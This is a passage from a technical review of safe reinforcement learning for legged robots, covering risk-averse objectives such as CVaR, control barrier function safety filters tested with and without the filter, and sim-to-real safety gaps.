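Exploration can also make a learner cautious when there is no cliff. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) covers bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several levers and sees only that lever's payoff. In the simplest case, lever A always pays 0 and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. The two levers have the same average payoff, so Haupt and Narayanan call an algorithm risk-neutral if it ends up pulling both equally often. They prove that under ε-greedy learning the probability of pulling A approaches 1, which they call perfect risk aversion. The algorithm records each lever's average payoff and usually pulls the lever with the highest average, but it has no rule about variance.

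The bias comes from how the algorithm collects its data. With ε at 0.1, the algorithm pulls B on 95 per cent of rounds while B's average is above zero, but on only 5 per cent while it is below. If B starts well by luck, frequent new pulls soon bring its average back towards zero. If B starts badly, new pulls come 19 times more slowly, and the estimate can stay too low for a long time. As ε shrinks, these unlucky spells grow longer until they take up nearly all the rounds.

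The proof requires exploration to fade to zero, but slowly enough that the exploration rates sum to infinity, as they do when ε is 1/t. One of the best levers must pay a fixed amount, and the payoffs of the others must be symmetric and continuous, although the result also covers the lever that pays 1 or −1. Haupt and Narayanan then relaxed some of these conditions in simulation, running each case 100 times. Risk aversion persisted when the payoffs were lopsided and when they centred on a value other than zero. When no lever paid a fixed amount and the levers differed only in how widely their payoffs varied, the algorithm was still risk-averse, but not perfectly so.

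In another simulation, the risky lever had the better average payoff, 0.1 against a sure 0. The algorithm still avoided it for a long time, although in theory it must eventually find the better lever. If a robot's training stops on a fixed date, it may end before this happens.

Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that lever, so that results from rarely chosen levers count for more. This restores risk neutrality with two levers if the algorithm explores enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the full probability instead makes the estimates unbiased, but in simulation it made the algorithm risk-seeking. The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any lever with few pulls, and it works for any number of levers.

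The theorem applies to a learner that keeps a separate average for each lever, whereas a robot's neural network shares what it learns across many situations. Training with thousands of simulated copies of a robot also produces many outcomes of an action before the policy abandons it, which probably weakens the effect. The same mechanism could still operate in any robot that collects its own data. If a policy avoids gravel after a few early falls, it stops collecting the data that might have shown that gravel is passable.

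### Putting caution into the objective

Engineers can build a particular attitude to risk into what the algorithm maximises. For this they need a measure that separates frequent small harms from rare disasters, which an average cannot do. For example, a robot that always causes 1 unit of damage and a robot with a 1 per cent chance of causing 100 units both average 1 unit, so a limit on average damage either allows both or forbids both. Averaging only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes separates them. The first robot still scores 1, but the second scores 20, because its worst 5 per cent consists of the 1 per cent of cases that cause 100 units of damage and another 4 per cent that cause none.

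This measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Applied to returns, where low numbers are bad, CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, use the formula

CVaR_α(R) = the largest value, over all η, of E[η − max(η − R, 0)/α]

R is the return, and the η that gives the largest value is the threshold below which the worst outcomes lie. For the gamble, R is either −100 or 0 and the best η is 0, which gives a CVaR of −1/0.05, or −20. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

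CVaR also distinguishes between two policies that both meet the CMDP budget of 5. The first speeds on one step in twenty, and the second speeds throughout one run in twenty. The average cost of the worst 5 per cent of runs is about 5 under the first policy and 100 under the second.

To train a robot on such a measure, the algorithm needs to estimate the spread of returns as well as their average. Many training programs use a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from each state and is not used after training. An ordinary critic outputs one number, the expected return, while the critic in distributional reinforcement learning outputs a set of numbers that represent equally likely returns.

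In an invented example, a robot can climb a tall step or walk round it, and the critic predicts four outcomes for each choice. The predictions are −10, 4, 6 and 8 for the climb, and 1 in all four cases for the detour. The averages are 2 and 1, so a risk-neutral algorithm favours the climb. CVaR at a level of 0.5 averages only the lower two numbers in each set, which gives −3 for the climb and 1 for the detour, so a risk-averse algorithm favours the detour. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) applies this idea to four-legged robots, where the risks are sudden changes of terrain, outside disturbances and uncertain loads.

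The critic can learn only about bad outcomes that occur in training. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) distinguishes the risk that comes from chance in the world from the risk that comes from not knowing how the world works. A critic trained in simulation covers the second kind only as far as the engineers have varied the simulator.

### A robot with a risk setting

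*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that lets an operator change the robot's attitude to risk as it walks. The policy receives the risk setting as a number, alongside the commanded speed. During training, the program drew a new setting at random with each command and weighted the critic's predictions to match. Risk-averse settings gave more weight to bad outcomes, and risk-seeking settings gave more to good ones. The rewards stayed the same throughout. The main version used the Wang metric, which shifts the weights smoothly and gives every outcome some weight. A version with CVaR performed worse in simulation, which Schneider and colleagues suggest may be because CVaR disregards part of the distribution.

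In a simulated obstacle course, the robot at its risk-averse setting descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. At the risk-seeking setting, it attempted all three. It usually got over the barrier, but it often crashed in the pit and fell on most descents of the stairs.

The researchers then commanded the real ANYmal to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. They ran 45 trials, seven or eight for each combination of setting and step. A refusal is a trial in which the robot did not actively try to climb, often standing in front of the step instead.

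| Risk setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: refused / failed / climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 25% / 50% / 25% | 85.7% / 14.3% / 0% |
| Neutral | 12.5% / 75% / 12.5% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Seeking | 0% / 37.5% / 62.5% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

The same network produced every row, and changing one input made the robot try the tall step every time, so it was able to try even when it refused. No setting got it up that step, so refusing was the right response. At the lower step, caution meant missing some climbs the robot could have made, because the risk-seeking robot climbed it more often than not. The risk-averse robot climbed the lower step more often than the neutral one, but there were so few attempts that the difference was a single climb.

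Schneider and colleagues also tried to produce the same range of attitudes to risk by changing the reward for following the speed command. The most cautious setting cut that reward to zero, and the robot learned to stop walking. Weighting the outcomes instead made the robot cautious while still rewarding it for moving.

It is hard to say whether ANYmal has internalised a norm of caution. The policy itself can produce cautious behaviour without a filter, but an operator or a planning program supplies the number that determines whether the robot is cautious. A safety test at one setting would reveal little about the robot's behaviour at others.

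### Choosing among attitudes

Zeng and Dixit trained a separate policy for each attitude to risk, using a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. Each policy maximises expected return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a floor, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for falling below that floor. They trained all the policies in simulation on flat ground, with noisy sensor readings and varied joint settings. They then compared policies at five levels of α, from 0.05 to 0.75, with an ordinary PPO policy in eight altered simulations.

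The best policy depended on the problem. Lower levels of α did better when velocity readings drifted, motor commands arrived late, the ground was rough or something pushed the robot. With drifting readings or late commands, the policy with α at 0.05 scored nearly twice as high as PPO. A milder level of 0.25 did best with altered friction and outdated sensor readings, while PPO did best with altered motor gains and on a slope. Caution learned on flat ground therefore helped with several problems absent from training, but not all.

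Zeng and Dixit tested three policies on a real Go2 robot on flat ground, a ramp, and a stretch of turf with soft cones hidden under it. On flat ground, all three succeeded every time, and PPO was the fastest.

| Policy | Success on the ramp | Success on the turf |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 (most averse) | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% |
| PPO | 30% | 55% |

These percentages are approximate at best, because Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials of each policy on each surface, and neither 55 nor 85 per cent of 15 is a whole number. The failures they describe are more informative. Under PPO, the robot lost its balance when a foot met something unexpected. Under the most risk-averse policy, which gives the most weight to its worst outcomes, the robot took shorter steps, sometimes could not climb the ramp, and could stop advancing altogether when commanded to walk at full speed.

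Zeng and Dixit therefore added a selector, a program that tries the three policies in turn and increasingly uses the one with the highest average reward. It gives a bonus to policies it has tried less often. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled within about two minutes on the policy that earned the most reward. On the turf, it ruled out the policy with α at 0.05, which had kept the robot on its feet most often but earned less reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the selector does not account for the risk of failure, so it does not favour safer policies that earn less. Training a cautious policy offers little protection if the selector chooses only by average reward.

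### When the neutral setting isn't neutral

Attempts to adjust a learner's attitude to risk are much older than these robots. Howard and Matheson proposed in 1972 to value an uncertain outcome by a formula that takes its spread into account. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, devised a simple learning rule based on that idea. An ordinary rule moves an estimate by the same fraction of the error whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. Theirs gives more weight to disappointments if the learner is to be risk-averse, and to pleasant surprises if it is to be risk-seeking. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, the estimate settles at

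mean + (β/2) × variance

where β is the risk setting, negative for aversion and positive for risk-seeking. With β at −1, a lever whose payoffs have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 is worth as much as a sure payoff of 0.75.

Delétang and colleagues tested the rule on a small simulated grid, where a learner had to reach a reward without stepping into water. On half of its moves, a wind pushed it one cell in a random direction. The risk-averse learners took the longest path, well away from the water, and the risk-seeking ones took the shortest, right beside it. The neutral learner took a path in between and collected the most reward on average. These routes were even clearer when the researchers turned the wind off, so each learner kept its usual distance from the water even when the wind could no longer push it in. The most risk-averse learner did not always reach the reward.

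In a second experiment, they used a method called meta-training, in which networks with memory train on many different two-lever problems. Such a network can adapt to a new pair of levers from the payoffs it sees, without changing its weights. One lever always gave the same payoff, the other's payoff varied, and each network had 20 pulls. Networks trained with different values of β required different amounts of extra average payoff before they chose the variable lever, mostly in the order the theory predicts.

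The network trained with β at 0 should have been indifferent between two levers with the same average payoff, but it slightly favoured the one with the guaranteed payoff. Delétang and colleagues believe that noisy exploration during training caused this, but they report no test of it. Their explanation would fit the cliff example, where exploration also produced unintended caution.

Engineers could train two robots in the same simulator, with the same rewards, and get different safety margins. The algorithms might treat exploratory accidents differently, exploration might end sooner for one robot, or one objective might give extra weight to bad outcomes. A robot's caution is therefore weak evidence that it learned to be careful from its surroundings. Better evidence would come from training a second robot with the same algorithm, exploration and objective in a less dangerous simulator, and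 finding that it took more risks.

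## Does a robot stay safe when its safety filter is switched off?

The effect of a safety filter is easier to trace than the source of a robot's caution, because engineers can switch the filter off. They train the robot with the filter running, freeze the policy, and run it on the same tasks with and without the filter. Any extra collisions without the filter show how much the policy relied on it.

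### A speed limit that tightens near obstacles

Most of the filters in these experiments use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a humanoid walking near a pillar, Yang and colleagues take the distance from the robot to the centre of the pillar and subtract the radius of each, so h is the width of the gap between them.

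Requiring h to stay above zero isn't enough, since a robot running at full speed a centimetre from the pillar meets that requirement until the moment it crashes. The filter therefore limits how fast the gap may close:

∇h · v ≥ −αh

Here v is the robot's velocity. The gradient ∇h points in the direction that widens the gap fastest, so ∇h · v is the rate at which the gap grows. The engineer chooses α, and a larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. For example, if α is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from the pillar can approach it at up to 1 metre per second, a robot 0.4 metres away can approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and a robot touching the pillar cannot move any closer. If the robot always approaches at the maximum permitted speed, the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

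This reasoning assumes that the robot adjusts its velocity continuously, whereas a simulator updates it in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the gap still stays above almost the same curve, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. Their humanoid simulation uses steps of 0.005 seconds.

For a single condition, an exact formula gives the closest velocity that meets it. Writing a for ∇h and b for −αh, the corrected velocity is

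v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a / |a|²

Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres from the pillar, α is again 0.5, and the policy proposes moving towards the pillar at 1 metre per second and sideways at 0.5. The condition limits the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second, so the filter reduces it to that and leaves the sideways speed alone, and the robot slides round the pillar. The formula for this correction needs only a few multiplications. Many other filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which would be slow with thousands of simulated robots.

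### Penalising the need for a correction

CBF-RL uses the filter in training in two ways. The simulated robot carries out the corrected action, so it rarely hits anything. The training program also adds a reward term that depends on what the policy proposed before the correction:

min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

The "min" term is zero for a safe proposal and otherwise equals the size of the breach. The rest falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows, and σ sets how quickly. In the pillar example, the breach contributes −0.8 and, with σ at 0.5, the correction contributes −0.92.

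In the two-dimensional navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply this term by 100, so that proposal would lose the policy about 172 points. Heading straight for the goal at full speed earns 20 points a step, so the penalty is larger than the reward for eight such steps, even though the filter prevents the collision.

To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained four policies on the navigation task: one with both, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty and one with neither. They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the agent reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

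| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the two policies trained behind it were almost indistinguishable. With it off, their success rates differed by 54 percentage points.

The filter-only policy did badly because the filter hid the consequences of its proposals. In the pillar example, proposals to approach at 1, 0.5 and 0.2 metres per second all lead to the same motion and the same reward, so training does not favour the safe proposal. The policy also learns little from the collision penalty, because the filter prevents collisions. The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty could hit obstacles and lose reward for it, which may be why it did better. Another possible reason is that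 the filter-only policy learned to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to steer it round obstacles. Yang and colleagues do not test either explanation.

The policy learned nearly all of its safe behaviour from the penalty. Training with the filter as well raised success with the filter off from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference of eight environments in 1,000 that could easily be chance. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's motion. Success with the filter off was then 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with both and 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the penalty alone. The filter also kept the agent safe during training and sped up learning. Yang and colleagues give one figure per method and don't report the spread between training runs, so even the larger difference might shrink if they repeated the training.

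By this test, the policy trained with both parts had internalised most of the limit, but it still failed in 7.3 per cent of environments without the filter, compared with 1 per cent with it. The test environments also had the same kinds of obstacle in new arrangements, in the same simple world where an agent moves at whatever velocity it is given.

### On a real humanoid

A Unitree G1 humanoid is a much harder case, because its policy sets target positions for 12 leg joints and the robot has to stay upright. With no filter running, Yang and colleagues' G1 walked round obstacles against its operator's commands, on a course that also included stairs. A depth camera located the obstacles, and a program approximated them as cylinders.

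On the stairs, the danger is that the robot catches its toe on the next step. Yang and colleagues therefore defined h as the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, the vertical face of the step. The robot could not see the stairs and climbed using only its sense of its own joints and motion. During training, however, the critic (the network that predicts returns) received a height map of the ground, so the training program could penalise the policy for approaching a riser it could not see. The robot learned to judge from its own movement when to climb and how high to lift its feet, and it climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high.

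This is a strong argument for putting safety into the policy. A filter needs the value of h, and on these stairs the robot had no measurement to compute it from. Even where sensors can measure the distance, noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter harder to use on a real machine, as Yang and colleagues point out.

In another trial, the robot climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers, while a robot running a policy trained without the CBF method clipped its feet and stumbled. The stair training also included a reward for foot clearance that took account of the step ahead, and a penalty on the force of the swinging foot. It isn't clear whether the comparison policy was trained with these, so they may explain some of the difference.

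The G1 runs show that a humanoid can avoid obstacles without a filter after this training, but Yang and colleagues report no success rates or numbers of trials, so its reliability is unknown. They also did not run a filter-only policy on the G1, so the most striking result of the navigation task was not tested on hardware. Nor do they explain how the filter's corrections, which apply to walking velocity and foot motion, reached the joint commands in training.

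### Can the robot still stop?

The CBF condition used in the navigation task assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. A real robot needs time and distance to brake, so it can satisfy the condition and still be unable to avoid a collision a moment later. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses this with a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop safely.

The robot is a Unitree Go2. Its navigation policy sets forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a separate walking policy, which stays unchanged, moves the legs. At each decision, the filter takes 120 distance readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures range with laser light. It then simulates a stopping manoeuvre over the next four seconds and checks the distance to each of the 120 points at 20 moments, making 2,400 checks in total. The modelled robot takes about 25 centimetres to stop from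 its top speed of 2 metres per second.

A separate check requires the robot to end the manoeuvre at least 60 centimetres beyond its normal safety boundary. SAFTER takes wider detours than the other methods, and some of its advantage may come from this extra clearance rather than from looking ahead. Cinun and Hu's comparisons do not separate the two effects.

Enforcing thousands of conditions separately is slow. Cinun and Hu combine the results c₁, c₂, … into a single number with a smooth version of the minimum:

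−(1/κ) log(e^(−κc₁) + e^(−κc₂) + …)

This number is never higher than the smallest c, so if it is positive, every check has passed. The filter can then treat it as one barrier function and calculate a single correction with a formula, much as CBF-RL does. SAFTER took 2.5 milliseconds to make one correction for one robot, while a filter that enforced every condition separately took 30.5 milliseconds. For a batch of 100 robots, SAFTER still took 2.5 milliseconds, while the other filter took about 2.5 seconds. This difference is important because training uses 256 simulated robots at once.

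SAFTER also changes how the policy learns from corrections. A learning algorithm improves a policy by estimating how a small change in the proposed action would affect the return. When the filter is limiting how fast the robot approaches an obstacle, proposing a faster approach has no effect, but proposing more sideways speed does. SAFTER's learning algorithm accounts for this exactly, so the policy can learn to steer round the obstacle instead of proposing a faster approach. This alone gives the policy no reason to stop proposing the blocked approach, so Cinun and Hu also subtract a small penalty that grows with the square of the correction.

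With its look-ahead filter, SAFTER first reached 90 per cent success after about 4.06 million simulated steps, roughly 31 per cent fewer than the same learner needed without a filter. Filters that checked only the present moment made learning slightly slower than it was with no filter.

### A second group tests CBF-RL

Cinun and Hu tested SAFTER, CBF-RL, SEA-Nav and CBF-CF on the training maps, with each method's filter on and off. SEA-Nav trains four-legged robots to navigate quickly by lidar, and CBF-CF uses a filter that checks only current safety. A run failed if the robot hit an obstacle, touched the boundary wall or fell. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

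| Method | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Failures, filter off | Failures, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| CBF-CF | 76.6% | 90.1% | 20.7% | 8.0% |

CBF-RL's main claim held up in this test, because switching off its filter lowered the success rate by only half a percentage point. The policy may have learned everything the filter enforced, or the filter may have had little effect. The 9.3 per cent failure rate with the filter running suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

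SAFTER depended on its filter more than CBF-RL did. Its failures rose about sixteenfold when the filter was switched off, yet it still failed half as often as CBF-RL did without its filter. The failure rate without the filter measures how well a policy follows the safety norm on its own. The drop in success when the filter is switched off measures how much the policy relies on it, so a policy with a poor filter can show a small drop and still be unsafe.

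SAFTER and CBF-CF both trained with filters of the same general kind, but without their filters, CBF-CF failed in 20.7 per cent of runs and SAFTER in 4.9 per cent. A filter that accounts for braking apparently encourages routes that need fewer corrections. However, results varied a good deal between evaluations, with standard deviations in filter-off success of 7.1 percentage points for SAFTER and 13.8 for CBF-CF.

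Cinun and Hu's test of CBF-RL is valuable because it comes from a second group, but they were also presenting a rival method. They do not describe how they trained their version of CBF-RL, and its performance may depend on settings such as the penalty weight. Their task also differed from Yang and colleagues' navigation task, in which the agent could change velocity instantly.

### Unfamiliar maps

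The training maps contained rows of cylindrical obstacles with a radius of 60 centimetres. Cinun and Hu built three new maps that differed from these by increasing amounts. The first had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The second had narrower passages between the rows. The third had obstacles of different sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. They ran each method with its filter on for 500 episodes per map, then tested some of the methods on a real Go2 in two obstacle layouts.

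| Method | Least changed | More changed | Most changed | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| CBF-CF | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| CBF-RL | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No filter in training or use | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

CBF-RL's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points on the map that differed least from training. Part of the drop was due to slowness rather than danger, because CBF-RL ran out of time in 13.6 per cent of runs, but it also failed in 25.2 per cent. On the same map, SEA-Nav nearly matched SAFTER's success rate and reached the goal in less than half the time. It failed every run on the map that differed most from training, so good performance near the training conditions was a poor guide to performance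 further from them.

One variant used SAFTER's look-ahead but computed the correction by numerical optimisation. It scored 99.4, 75.0 and 67.4 per cent on the three simulated maps, close enough to SAFTER's results to suggest that the stopping check and its clearance matter more than the formula for the correction.

Cinun and Hu's experiments show that the SAFTER policy works without its filter on familiar maps, and that the policy and filter together work fairly well on changed ones. They report no results for the policy alone on the changed maps, so it is unknown whether it stays safe in a new place, which is the evidence a claim of internalisation would most need.

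Even with its filter on, SAFTER failed in 38.6 per cent of runs on the most changed map. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified robot that moves exactly as the model predicts and whose filter acts continuously. The real filter updates ten times a second and accounts only for obstacles in its current scan. The guarantee also does not cover falls or errors in following commands.

On the real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials in the first layout and 23 of 30 in the second, while CBF-RL succeeded in 19 and 0. Thirty trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so the gap in the first layout could be chance, but the gap in the second is too large for chance to be a reasonable explanation. SAFTER kept its filter on in use. Cinun and Hu do not say whether the other methods' filters ran on the hardware, so the comparison cannot show how much any of the policies achieved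 without a filter.

### When independence has a price

In CBF-RL's navigation task, nearly all of what the robot learned about safety came from penalising unsafe proposals. Cinun and Hu's results were less favourable to SAFTER's penalty for corrections. When they retrained SAFTER without it and tested on the changed maps with the filter on, success fell from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent on the least changed map, but rose from 88.6 to 94.4 per cent on the next and from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent on the most changed.

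Without the penalty, failures fell on all three maps, from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent, from 11.4 to 1.8 per cent and from 38.6 to 20.6 per cent. That version ran out of time in 3 to 4 per cent of runs, which accounts for its lower success on the least changed map. Possibly, the policy that learned to avoid corrections picked up habits that suited only the training maps. A policy free to use the filter could rely on it where the obstacles were unfamiliar. Cinun and Hu report no test of the version without the penalty with its filter off, but CBF-RL's filter-only result suggests that such a policy might do badly in that test.

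The benefit also depended on how the policy learned from corrections. Cinun and Hu replaced SAFTER's exact calculation with a common shortcut, which assumes that any change in the proposed action passes through the filter unaltered. With the penalty kept, success on the most changed map dropped from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. Removing the penalty as well lowered it to 2 per cent, and also reduced success on the other two maps. The filter worked identically in all four versions, so how a policy learned from its corrections could determine whether the robot succeeded in most attempts or failed in nearly all of them.

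### The case for leaving the filter on

Some researchers think that engineers should not switch the filter off. Oh and colleagues support this view with a proof about a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable failure and leaves every other action unchanged. A policy trained and used behind the same perfect filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never causes a failure.

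The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy also acts safely behind the filter, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. Training behind the filter therefore doesn't lower the highest reward a robot can earn safely. An engineer can build the filter once and use the learning algorithm only to improve performance on the task.

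The theorem answers a common objection that filters hold learning back. It also explains why a policy trained only behind a filter can be useless without it. If two policies differ only in which unsafe actions they propose, and a perfect filter replaces those actions with the same safe one, both policies earn the same reward. Both can be optimal, even though one might steer into a wall once the filter is removed. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only for the policy and filter together.

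Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive laps inside a wall. One filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then braked. With this filter, the car never hit a pillar or crossed the wall in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods that trained without a filter. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and clearly more on the lap task with the braking filter. The braking filter could guarantee safety because a stationary car is safe, but a humanoid in mid-stride has no such easy way to stop.

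*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the argument to robots facing an opponent. Two Go2 robots competed to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The policy trained and used with the same filter won 76.5 per cent of its simulated games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. The researchers also trained four policies with penalties, cost budgets or early termination, and tested each with the filter added after training and without it.

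Adding the filter late made those policies up to 22.4 percentage points safer in the symmetrical game, but hardly more competitive. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter cut the win rate of the policy trained with early termination from 68.1 to 46 per cent without making it safer. The researchers attribute the poor results to policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which triggers corrections that interrupt their play.

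The policy that trained with the filter also did best against a human opponent. Over ten rounds in each role, it scored in seven as attacker and held out in seven as defender, with three safety violations in total. The researchers did not test it without the filter, so these results support keeping the filter and policy together but do not indicate what the policy had internalised.

These results suggest that a mismatch between training and use can cause problems, whether engineers add a filter after training or remove one that the policy trained with. CBF-RL's penalty reduces the mismatch by teaching the policy to propose actions that the filter would not change.

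### Enforcement on a humanoid

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* directly compares learned limits with enforced ones. It reports tests of the Unitree H1's walking policy with and without a CBF filter. The policy had learned its limits through Constraints as Terminations and was trained without the filter.

In total, the real robot broke its limits 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it. Breaches of the joint speed limits made up 1.05 a second of the total without the filter and all of the total with it. The filter included these speed limits but the policy's training did not, so the policy had no chance to internalise them. The filter removed every breach of the torque and position limits, which the training did cover.

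The engineers' filter can also enforce a limit that the training left out, and they can change its limits without retraining the policy. They demonstrated this on a Kinova robot arm whose policy had trained without any safety limits. When they changed the arm's starting posture, the unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but with the filter on, the arm stayed within the limit. In ordinary conditions, the filter made no measurable difference to the arm's movements.

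In the hardest tests, the humanoid did not stay upright for long even when the filter prevented breaches. In 200 simulated trials with aggressive speed commands, the median run lasted 2.59 seconds without the filter, usually ending when a joint passed its limit. With the filter, it lasted about 3 seconds and ended in a fall. On uneven ground, the robot survived for 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter, and the filter sometimes found no action that met all its conditions. A filter enforces the norms its designers specify, and none of these limits required the robot to stay upright.

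### Using both

Engineers can combine a trained-in norm with a filter. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter is unavailable in one run in ten because a sensor or program has failed. At the success rates from CBF-RL's navigation task, the policy trained with only the filter would fail in about 7.2 per cent of all runs, and the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty would fail in about 1.6 per cent. If the filter were always available, their failure rates would be 1.2 and 1.0 per cent.

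The calculation assumes that the filter fails at random. In practice, it is more likely to fail when the camera is dazzled, the robot's position is uncertain or the simulated model of its body is wrong. A learned policy often depends on the same sensors and model, so it may be least reliable when the filter fails.

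## Does safety learned in simulation hold on a real robot?

A policy that keeps its limits in simulation may not keep them on a real robot. Raibo stayed within its joint limits on an outdoor trail, but the Unitree H1 broke its torque limits more often than it had in simulation. Researchers call the difference between simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap.

### Where simulators go wrong

Physical contact is hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, explains that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces. To reduce computation, they leave out much of how soft materials deform and how friction varies. A robot's foot that grips in simulation may therefore slip on real ground.

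According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), the electrical and mechanical parts of real motors also introduce a lag, and commands that work in simulation can become delayed or unstable on the robot. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with an unmodelled delay of 0.05 seconds travels 10 centimetres further before it starts to brake, which could use up much of a learned safety margin.

A simulator has the exact position of every object, so engineers add random errors, often drawn from a simple bell curve, to the readings the policy receives. Real errors depend on the situation and persist from one moment to the next, so a policy trained on the simpler errors can fail on a real robot. For example, it may have learned to average several readings, which doesn't help if a camera overestimates the distance to a wall for a full second.

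*Physical AI* (2026) adds that the simulator's definition of success can be wrong. A simulation might count a part as correctly inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. A safety cost has a similar flaw if it counts only the kinds of contact the simulator models. To find errors in the physics, engineers can replay the same commands in simulation and on the robot and compare the results. Small errors grow once the policy is in control, because each one slightly changes the state, which slightly changes the policy's next action.

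### Why meeting the budget isn't enough

Training often pushes a policy right up to its cost budget, so any difference between simulation and reality that raises the cost causes a violation. A difference could also lower the cost, but training makes an increase more likely because it favours behaviour that earns reward at low simulated cost, including behaviour whose danger the simulator underestimates. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy may frequently visit states where the simulator makes this error.

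*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how well learned safety carries over to new conditions, though in simulated diabetes care rather than robotics. The researchers used eight safe-learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on others. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept blood glucose in the target range more than 80 per cent of the time and a clinical risk index below 5, which the paper gives as examples of safety constraints. On unseen patients, none of the seven met either criterion, and their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 per cent. The eighth algorithm did badly on both groups. A filter that predicted each patient's glucose and discouraged dangerous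 recommendations recovered part of the loss for most algorithms. Training on one patient is a harsh test, since engineers usually train robot policies on many simulated worlds.

Domain randomisation supplies those worlds and tends to make policies more cautious, as in the clearance example. However, the usual constraint limits only the average safety cost across them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 2 in nine simulated worlds and 30 in the tenth, where the floor is slippery. Its average cost is (9 × 2 + 30)/10 = 4.8, which is within a limit of 5. If the real floor resembles the one in the tenth world, the robot's cost is 30, six times the limit. The result also depends on how many slippery worlds the engineer included. With two in ten, the average would be 7.6 and the same policy would fail.

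Robust methods avoid this by requiring the policy to stay within its safety budget even in the worst-case environment. According to As and colleagues, these methods are difficult to scale and typically force engineers to change their training programs significantly.

A policy can also fail because every simulator is wrong in the same direction. In an example from As and colleagues, each of two actions leads either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. With numbers chosen for illustration, the first action leads to the costly state 55 per cent of the time in every simulator and 60 per cent of the time in reality. The second does so 50 per cent of the time in every simulator and 55 per cent in reality. If the safety budget allows the costly state 55 per cent of the time, training picks the first action, which earns more reward, and the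 real robot exceeds its budget. The simulators all agree and are each off by only 5 percentage points, so averaging across them doesn't cause the failure.

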